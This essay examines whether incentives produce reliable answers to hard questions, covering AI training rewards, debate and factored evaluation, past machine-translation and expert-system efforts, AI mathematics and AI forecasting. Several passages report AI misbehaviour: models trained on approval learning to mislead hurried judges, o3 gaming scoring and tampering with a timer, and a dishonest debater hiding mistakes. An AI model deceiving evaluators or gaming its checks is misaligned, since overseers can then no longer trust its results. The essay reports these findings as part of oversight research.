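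A larger reward doesn't reliably get better results even when the work is easier to check. *Bounties in Open Source Development on GitHub* (2019) examined 5,445 cash offers for fixing software problems. How early people made the offers and how often a project used them mattered more than the amount. But larger offers were associated with more fixes in projects that were offering cash for the first time.

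### What AI training rewards

AI developers face the same problem when they train models to answer questions. For mathematics and programming, they can have a model try a problem many times, use a program to check the results, and adjust the model to make the successful approaches more likely. No such program exists for most advice, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

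The second method rewards approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), giving people only a few minutes to judge each answer. Training on human approval made a model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks, even though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Judges with more time would have caught more mistakes, but customers are often in a hurry too.

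Rewards from a program are more reliable, though a model can learn to earn them without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring or set-up in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case it tampered with the timer meant to measure its program's speed. This is the same problem as with the emissions test, except that developers can inspect the attempts and repair the scoring.

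Even accurate grading can encourage wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to build models that always guess.

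In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its older model o4-mini got 24% of short factual questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer the other 1%. A newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The usual score, which is the share of questions answered correctly, puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave wrong answers nearly three times as often.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

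*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure should decline. Under this penalty, a model scores better by being honest about its uncertainty, but the examiner must know the right answers. Examiners therefore can't apply it directly to a question that nobody has answered yet, though a model that learned to admit ignorance on questions with known answers might also do so on unanswered ones.

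Models are also becoming very good at persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), also by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results make a buyer's feeling of being convinced even weaker evidence than it used to be that an answer is right. They don't show that persuasive answers are usually wrong, because an honest adviser can use the same skills to explain a correct answer.

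### Reputation, bonds and arbitration

Reputation can give a provider a reason to be careful if bad answers drive away future customers. In the example of the two providers, careless work saves $90 per answer and raises the chance of a mistake from 20% to 70%. If buyers detect every mistake, careful work is more profitable when a detected mistake costs the provider more than $180 in future profit, which is $90 divided by the 50-percentage-point increase in the chance of a mistake. If buyers detect only one mistake in ten, the loss has to exceed $1,800, and if they never detect any, reputation gives the provider no reason to be careful.

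In Chen and colleagues' experiment at Google Answers, researchers with higher ratings from past customers gave significantly better answers, as judged by the trained raters. Edelman (2012), in *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers*, found that more experienced researchers received higher ratings. These findings show that ratings help buyers choose, but not that ratings make researchers work harder, since good researchers would earn good ratings either way. Both findings come from questions whose answers people could look up.

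Reputation did much less in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets, where its effects on honesty were small and inconsistent. In theory, it should have no effect there among purely selfish players, because everyone knew which round was the last. An expert has no reason to protect its reputation in the final round, so customers expect cheating then. That removes the reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

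A bond makes the provider pay for mistakes immediately. Knuteson (2016), in *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange*, proposes one that also avoids Arrow's paradox, because the buyer and the provider agree beforehand on what counts as an answer. The buyer gives an arbitrator $100 plus a $100 deposit, and the provider hands over the answer with a $50 bond. The arbitrator keeps $50 whatever happens. If the buyer proves by an agreed date that the answer is right, the provider gets the bond back and another $50. If she proves it wrong, the provider loses the bond and $100 goes to charity. The buyer gets her deposit back in both cases, so she has a reason to report the result but gains nothing by lying about it.

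If she never proves anything, she loses her deposit and the provider gets back only the bond. With these amounts, before research costs, a provider gains on average only if it is right more than half the time.

Knuteson also describes a simpler version in which everyone agrees beforehand on a test that the arbitrator can run, and the buyer can get her money back if the answer is wrong. Suppose a buyer pays either of the two providers above $150 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the provider forfeits a $60 bond when it is wrong. Ignoring the arbitrator's fee, the careful provider expects to make 0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $60 − $100, or $8 per answer. The careless one expects to lose $7, so the bond reverses the outcome of the earlier example.

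Knuteson gives no results from trading under this system. The system could work well for a question about a chemical reaction that a laboratory can test next month. It could also cover a forecast with a clear outcome, though a provider selling a ten-year forecast would have its money tied up for ten years. It doesn't cover the patient's decision about his eyes, because no arbitrator could establish afterwards which choice would have been better.

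### Breaking a check into smaller questions

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have surgery. One expert advises against it because the risks outweigh the benefits, and another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. The patient doesn't know enough to choose between them. Ought proposed using easier subquestions, a method it called factored evaluation, for decisions like this.

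He can, however, ask the experts which considerations people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. If one expert lists appearance, cost and complications, and another lists fraud and cancer, he can read the posts and reward the better summary. He can do the same with the latest clinical trial. The summaries he has checked then help him judge answers to the harder question of which considerations matter for his decision. He can go on to ask how surgery and glasses compare on each one, and what he should do given those comparisons. At every stage, he uses answers he has already checked to decide which experts to reward.

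Ought tested the idea on reading comprehension, where it knew the right answers. In one example, a judge had to decide whether Project Habakkuk could have worked. This was a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. The experts had read an article about it, but the judge hadn't. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, said that one expert was told to be accurate and another to trick the judge.

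One argument for the project was that a television programme had built a boat from the material. By asking smaller questions, the judges could narrow the dispute over this argument to a choice between two quotations from the article. One made clear that the presenters had built a small boat but doubted the method would work for an aircraft carrier. Someone who knew nothing about the rest of the dispute could see that this quotation answered the question better.

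In 2019 Stuhlmüller hoped for fairly conclusive evidence within a year on limited kinds of questions. Ought published mixed results in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which describes an experiment where each participant saw only one step of an argument about film reviews. Participants caught some invalid arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle even for short arguments. Small errors add up quickly, because if each step is 95% reliable, ten steps are all correct only about 60% of the time.

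The method has been more useful for checking claims against documents. In *Factored Verification* (2023), George and Stuhlmüller split AI-written summaries of academic papers into claims and checked each one against the papers. When GPT-4 revised its summaries using these checks, unsupported claims fell from an average of 0.84 per summary to 0.46, although these counts came from the same method. So factored evaluation can make a long answer checkable if the answer rests on recorded facts. It can't supply a missing fact, and the patient still has to decide how much he minds wearing glasses.

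### Debate between models

Another approach has two AI models argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge need not follow the whole argument, because each model has an incentive to point out the weakest part of the other's case. In a mathematical version with perfect players, a judge with limited computing power can settle every problem in a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

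Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story to support their claims, and the judges could trust that the quotations were genuine. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI judges and got mixed results on tasks where the judge had all the relevant information but was less capable than the debaters.

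In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on real disputes. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or one adviser alone. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and it helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics. Scientists had already established which of these claims were true, so the experiment measured whether debate helps people recognise existing knowledge.

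The advantage may shrink when one side is much more capable. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which compare players' strength in chess, to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system. With a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates, compared with 14% or less in the other three games they studied. Even at 52%, few customers would pay for the answers.

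A dishonest model can also cheat at debate in a way the judge may be unable to detect, by presenting a long argument containing a mistake that neither side has enough computing power to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules to address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, without having to point to the exact mistake. They proved that an honest model can win under these rules with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that tiny changes in those probabilities don't affect the conclusion too much.

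That condition is reasonable for many arguments with plenty of independent evidence, but less so for a forecast built on a long chain of uncertain steps. A debate about how many jobs a new technology will destroy in twenty years could still expose a false statistic or a bad comparison. But if neither model has any way to forecast the number, the judge can only choose between two guesses.

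## What happened when well-funded answering services were tried

Governments and companies have several times spent large sums on machines meant to answer hard questions. These attempts are a fair test of the argument from profit, because the funders wanted the answers and had the money. But those that failed could have failed because of poor management or too few customers, not only because they lacked a working method.

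### Machine translation up to 1966

American intelligence agencies and scientists wanted to read Soviet publications in the 1950s, but most of them knew no Russian. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated carefully selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of about 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought machines might be translating in several important fields within five years.

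Over the next decade the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research. They then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them on this work. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine without human help and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

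Programmers had given the computers dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, but no good way to choose between the meanings of a word. Russian has one word for both "cell" and "cage" and another for both "tissue" and "fabric", so the Air Force's system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Another system called guinea pigs "maritime piglets", a roughly literal translation of their Russian name. A third printed the alternatives side by side, as in "world/peace", so readers had to choose.

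People scored 29% lower on comprehension and read 21% more slowly with unedited machine translations of physics texts than with human translations. Editors could fix the machine translations, but paying them used up the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation, while a government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per thousand English words for better work.

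The market was small too. ALPAC estimated that the United States spent about $22 million a year on translation. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and needed only about 300 of them in an average month.

The missing method was the more basic of the two obstacles, because even with more customers, programmers would not have known how to make a computer choose between cells and cages. Victor Yngve, who worked on the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee that researchers lacked basic knowledge and that it was "anybody's guess" when they would obtain it. He expected them to succeed eventually, and thought translation would then be economical because computers were improving so fast.

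The committee's estimate of the market was also too narrow, since it counted only what people paid for human translation. ALPAC heard that one free translation programme received five times as many requests as it could handle, but dismissed them because it said demand for almost anything free is insatiable. Demand for free translation later became the market. Google said in 2016 that its free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day. Nobody would have paid human translators the $1.6 billion a day that this would have cost at $16 per thousand words.

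Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The committee had not wanted all the research to stop. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the computer study of language, in effect paying for the missing knowledge instead of the service. But according to Hutchins (1996), most of the funded research on language processing had been for full-scale translation, so the field had little other work to turn to. Locke (1975) wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning. The loss of funding may have delayed a working translation service, but nobody can say by how much.

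Hand-written rules did work for some purposes. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins from English into French, which was feasible because forecasters use few words and repeat the same phrases. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a free rule-based translator on the web. Its translations were often clumsy, but people who only wanted the gist of a foreign page used it anyway. Programmers could therefore make something useful without solving the problem of meaning, and Cold War readers had gone without it partly because they didn't have cheap desktop computers.

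### The Fifth Generation and expert systems

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. It wanted machines that could converse in ordinary language, draw on expert knowledge and translate. Early plans called for a translator with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The ministry spent more than $400 million.

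Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. For example, given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can list everyone's grandparents. The researchers built computers with hundreds of processors that deduced in parallel, and by 1992 they reported over 100 million deductions a second, the lower end of their original target. The machines still could not hold a conversation, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it.

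The project failed because of its method. Faster deduction was of little use without a way to give the machine the millions of everyday facts that people rely on when they talk. Bad management is a poor explanation, since the project met its main engineering target. Ordinary computers had by then become fast enough to ruin the market for specialized ones, but nobody could hold a conversation with an ordinary computer either.

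American companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Most estimates put their spending on AI at over $1 billion a year by the late 1980s. One of the best expert systems, XCON, worked out which parts each customer's order required at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The company put the savings at up to $40 million a year. Its engineers already knew how to configure a computer, and a mistake would show up when somebody tried to assemble the parts.

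MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, failed for different reasons. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Although the method worked for this narrow question, at least on ten patients, doctors never used MYCIN routinely. They would have had to type in answers to a long series of questions, few wards had computers, and it was unclear who would be liable for a mistake.

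Companies that tried to extend expert systems to broader questions faced the same shortage of knowledge as the Japanese project. Specialists often couldn't state the rules they followed, and each new rule could conflict with old ones. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. His team put in more than a thousand person-years and recorded millions of statements. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never acquired the general understanding Lenat had hoped for.

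### Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one in many ways, and responded only when its confidence score was high enough. This suited the quiz because nearly every answer was already in an encyclopedia.

The next year the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas hired IBM to build a system to advise cancer doctors. By the time the hospital put the project on hold in 2016, it had spent $62 million and had not used the system to treat patients. Auditors from the University of Texas found that the hospital had managed the project badly. It had avoided the normal competitive bidding and had paid some bills without confirming that the suppliers had done the work. It had also switched to a new electronic records system, and nobody had updated the IBM system to work with it.

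The auditors explicitly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked, so this project is weak evidence that a method was missing. Another IBM product, Watson for Oncology, is better evidence. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, taught it which treatments they preferred. The news site STAT reported in 2018 that they had trained it on a small number of invented patients, and that IBM's internal documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe.

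Hospitals elsewhere checked how often Watson's recommendations matched those of their own doctors. In Bengaluru they matched in 93% of breast cancer cases, after the doctors had reconsidered the cases where they first disagreed with Watson. At a South Korean hospital they matched in 49% of colon cancer cases. Neither figure shows whether patients would have lived longer on Watson's advice. A system that learns the preferences of one hospital's doctors can spread their expertise, but it can give better answers than theirs only by luck.

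The market was large enough, but IBM's Watson had trouble reading doctors' notes, which are full of abbreviations and gaps, and for many kinds of patient nobody had run the trials that would show which treatment was best. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health data companies, then sold most of the business in 2022 for a reported price of a little over $1 billion.

### How the method changed

In the late 1980s another group at IBM stopped writing rules for translation. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from millions of sentences which words tend to correspond. For a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

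*P*(*e*) × *P*(*f* | *e*)

*P*(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e* in English. *P*(*f* | *e*) is the probability that *e* would be translated into French as *f*.

A program that estimates *P*(*e*) is a language model. It helps with the problem that the Air Force's programmers could not solve. People write "cells of different tissues" far more often than "cages of different fabrics", so the program would give the right phrase a higher probability without needing a rule about biology.

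Google used this statistical approach for its own translation service and switched to neural networks in 2016. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors in the new system's translations for several major language pairs. The following year Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that uses all the words in a passage to interpret each one, and tested it on translation. OpenAI and others then trained transformers to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. These models could translate, summarise and answer questions without a separate program for each task. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million users within two months. From 2024, training on problems with checkable answers made the models much better at long chains of reasoning.

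People wanted much the same things in 2022 as in 1954 and 1982. But by 2022, developers could train systems on text from the web, where people had written trillions of words for other reasons, and could use graphics chips that had grown powerful largely because people bought them to play video games. The Department of Defense could not have bought either in 1960 at any price. Profit did pay for much of the web and the chips, which partly supports the optimistic view of incentives. But most of that money came from advertising and games, and nobody waiting for a translator could have made the web arrive sooner by offering more for translations.

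Training language models on web text also suited the long-standing demand for translation and conversation unusually well, because people already do both and the web is full of examples. Cancer doctors got only part of what they wanted, because language models read messy notes much better than Watson did but can't learn from those notes which of two drugs works better if nobody has compared them.

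### Mathematics, where the answers are new

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all its FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

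The correction explains little of the rise in scores. If 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty, 29 were sound. The best model solved two or three problems, so even if all of those were sound, it solved only about 10% of the sound ones. However, the people who wrote these problems knew the answers.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions mathematicians had published long before. Thomas Bloom had marked the problems as open only because he didn't know of any solutions.

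A year later models were producing new proofs, including proofs for FrontierMath Erdős. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026 and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one AI agent responding to one prompt.

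OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a representative said the company had released about half the results without fully verifying them.

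By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority of results that had not been checked. Some of those papers are very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said he would have put one "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

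Even a proof in Lean can leave doubt about what it proves. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code contained a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

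A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another million-dollar prize problem. After the Lean code came out, the physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem statement specifically excludes. If he is right, OpenAI misdescribed a result that the computer had checked correctly.

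Mathematics has thus gone from unmet demand to something like an oversupply of proofs. AHM (2026), a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, complains that mathematicians never asked for this work. The scarce resource is now the time of people who can judge the proofs. Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, the results with sound Lean proofs would still far exceed what most experts expected from AI a year earlier.

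### One general model instead of many services

Drexler's 2019 report pictured a large collection of specialised systems. In a 2023 review of the report, he judged that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well but admitted that language models were far from anything he had anticipated. A single general technology was now providing many services. He added that general ability makes specialisation easier, since a developer can adapt one model to a task with extra training or instructions.

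Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, argued the same year that Drexler's model needed an update. Drexler had written shortly before language models showed what they could do, and Barnett saw the fact that so many services ran on copies of the same system as evidence against Drexler's model. In Drexler's defence, Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 still did a bounded job for whoever asked and had no long-term plans of its own. A less forgiving commenter wrote that the field could have developed into separate services that people combine like tools, but instead it had three big companies with three big models.

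The commenter was more accurate than Drexler about the form supply would take. Someone using Drexler's 2019 account to predict which answers would become available would have looked for a developer and a budget for each one, and would have missed most of what happened. Drexler can fairly reply that a service is defined by what it does for a client, regardless of the system behind it.

General models also make it harder to notice that a method is missing. The customers of 1966 knew they weren't getting good translations, because errors like "cages of different fabrics" were obvious. But a language model will write a fluent forecast of how disruptive a technology will be even if nobody knows how to predict that.

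### Expired verdicts and long waits

In 1960 the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who finds his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no existing or imaginable program could let a computer work this out, but language models now do it easily.

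He wrongly generalized from the methods he could imagine to all possible methods. ALPAC was more careful, calling early success very unlikely but admitting that nobody could rule it out. Nothing in the next twenty years contradicted that assessment.

Verdicts that rest on unproved assumptions may also be overturned. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that certain searches must take time that grows exponentially with problem size. If the claim holds up, some searches can be faster than computer scientists had assumed, although this alone would not make NP-complete problems easy.

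Anyone who calls an answer unobtainable should expect to be wrong fairly often in the end, but they can still be right for most of a customer's life. An intelligence analyst who was 30 at the Georgetown demonstration was 73 when AltaVista offered a free translator, and 92 when Google switched to neural networks. Japan's ministry wanted a computer that could converse in 1982, and the public got one 40 years later from an American company. In both cases, the incentive existed throughout, as did capable people who wanted to solve the problem.

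These waits don't reliably predict how long the next question will take. Mathematics went from 5% to saturation in 14 months once it had a general method and a quick way to check answers. Another question with both could move as quickly, while one with neither may take as long as translation did.

### The attempts that nobody recorded

Lists of successes make such waits seem more likely to end in an answer than they are. Suppose people badly want answers to 100 questions and eventually get answers to 30. Historians write about all 30, because each one became a product or a discovery. They write about only five of the 70 failures, because most failures ended when somebody quietly stopped paying. A reader of the histories finds 30 successes among 35 cases and concludes that demand produces an answer 86% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

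The failures that histories record are also unusual. We know what MD Anderson spent because it belongs to a public university whose auditors published a report. A private company that lost the same amount on the same idea could have kept the loss secret. People remember the failures of machine translation partly because it later worked, which makes for a good story about sceptics being proved wrong.

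AI companies' announcements also leave out failed attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI reported solving ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI gave the total number of problems, about 4,000. If each of the 372 groups of results corresponds to one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them. OpenAI said an average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, but that figure leaves out the failures. If the model spent as long on each failure, it used about 32 hours per result. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failed problems too, which would show other researchers where the method stops working. Some mathematicians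 suspect that the model itself came up with some of the questions. If so, 9% may be a poor guide to its success on questions that people had been asking.

Earthquake prediction is a well-documented example of unmet demand. Japan began a national research programme in 1965, and in 1978 it passed a law on the assumption that scientists might be able to warn of a great earthquake in the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo. Scientists gave no warning of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that killed nearly 20,000 people in the north-east. In 2017, 52 years after the programme began, a government panel concluded that scientists could not predict earthquakes accurately enough for the warnings planned under the law, and the Japanese public still has no prediction service.

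## Three answering services judged step by step

The machine translators of 1960 are easy to judge in hindsight, but buyers and funders usually have to judge a service before anyone knows whether it will succeed. The four checks of value, method, money and verification are most useful at that stage. They give very different results for AI tools that review published research, AI forecasters, and AI advisers on strategy and the social effects of new technologies. The percentages attached to the verdicts are judgements based on evidence up to early December 2026, not measurements.

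### Reviewing published research

A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents migraines is mostly asking what researchers have already found. The answer may be spread across forty papers, and a team can take a year to find, read and compare them. Elicit, which Ought built and spun off as a separate company in 2023, searches for relevant papers and extracts details such as the number of participants. "Deep research" products from OpenAI, Google and others browse the web for several minutes or longer and write a report with citations.

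People want these services. In August 2022, when Elicit was still asking its users for donations, it had about 10,000 monthly users, according to Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session. Users said it saved them one or two hours a week. If a researcher's time is worth $30 an hour, saving one hour a week is worth about $130 a month, more than the $49 a month that Elicit's Pro plan cost in 2025. OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025 for customers who paid $200 a month and could request 100 reports a month, so each report cost $2 for someone who used the full allowance.

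A method is also available, because Ought's approach of asking smaller questions suits research papers. To find out whether a study was double-blind, meaning neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment, Elicit could ask separately about the placebo, the participants and the researchers. At the lowest level, a model only has to decide whether one paragraph mentions a placebo and point to the relevant words.

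AI seems to be better at reading papers than at finding them. In 2025 Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system they had built for systematic reviews, which are meant to cover every relevant study. It extracted data correctly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the usual pair of human reviewers. That year, Lau and Golder used Elicit to repeat the searches for four published reviews. Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the studies in those reviews, whereas the original searches had found 94.5%. But 41.8% of the papers Elicit returned were relevant, compared with 7.6% for the original searches.

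Suppose there are 40 relevant studies. On those averages, a team using a traditional search would sort through about 500 papers to find 38 of the relevant studies, while a team using Elicit would sort through about 38 papers to find 16. Using Elicit is a good tradeoff for a student who wants an overview, but a bad one for a committee deciding whether a drug is safe, since the 24 studies it misses may include the ones that report side effects.

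AI models have improved a lot since those tests, so the current figures are probably better. Part of the problem is that a model can't read papers missing from its provider's database. In 2022 an Elicit user complained that it had missed studies in fields the user knew well, and Ought replied that it was adding more sources. Money helps here because it pays for access to publishers' papers and for the computers needed to run longer searches.

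Users can check what is in a report more easily than what is missing from it. If Elicit gives the wrong number of participants for a study, anyone who opens the paper can see the mistake, but a summary of 16 studies reads as smoothly as a summary of 40. OpenAI warned at launch that deep research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain its claims were.

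A report can also accurately summarize mistaken research. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published the results of repeating 100 experiments. Nearly all the originals had produced statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. So a review service tells customers what researchers have reported, when they may have wanted to know what is true.

A service that finds and summarises research well enough to save a careful user time very probably exists already (about 95%). The chance that one will match a good human team on a complete review by the end of 2027, with nobody checking its work, is much lower, perhaps 60%. The best evidence would be a blind test in which independent experts looked for omissions as well as errors. If the leading tools still missed more than about one in ten relevant studies, 60% would be too high.

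### Forecasting events within a year

Forecasters have to go beyond what anyone has published, and good ones used to be slow and expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. AI forecasters are usually ordinary language models with extra software that guides their research and combines several estimates. In an autumn 2025 contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, the developers of the 15 most successful systems spent about $1.40 per question to run them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses.

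A founder of the forecasting company Preseen says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. Another start-up, Mantic, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government.

Some developers also bet on their own forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result may not be typical, since newspapers don't usually report on people who lose $35.

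It is harder to tell whether these systems are as good as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict events that haven't happened yet. About half the questions come from data such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well they would do on the newer questions.

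Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable. In 2024 the humans worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and revise them. Many questions also came with a market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, so it was practically copying them.

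In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with those prices. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none did demonstrably better. Dominus allowed for the number of tests, because if all 527 had only matched the price, about 26 would have passed an ordinary significance test by luck. The superforecasters' median forecast came close but didn't clearly beat the price either. These questions therefore can't establish that humans or machines add anything to a publicly available price.

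The contest on Metaculus is fairer because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, using a score that is zero when the two teams do equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup, which hundreds of people entered.

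Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08. A customer who picks an AI forecaster at random shouldn't expect it to do as well as the best ones.

There is roughly a 90% chance that a service about as good as the best human forecasters exists for clear questions that resolve within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026. A decisive human win would lower this estimate, especially if the humans worked in teams and the questions came without market prices.

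### Why longer forecasts are different

Nearly all this evidence concerns the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known results are mostly those that resolved soonest. Lukas Finnveden explains why success on short-term questions may not carry over to longer forecasts in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI.

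Finnveden expects developers to have plenty of data for forecasts about the next day's news. One AI system can write the questions, another can answer them, and a third can mark the answers against the next day's paper. With enough practice, a forecaster can learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

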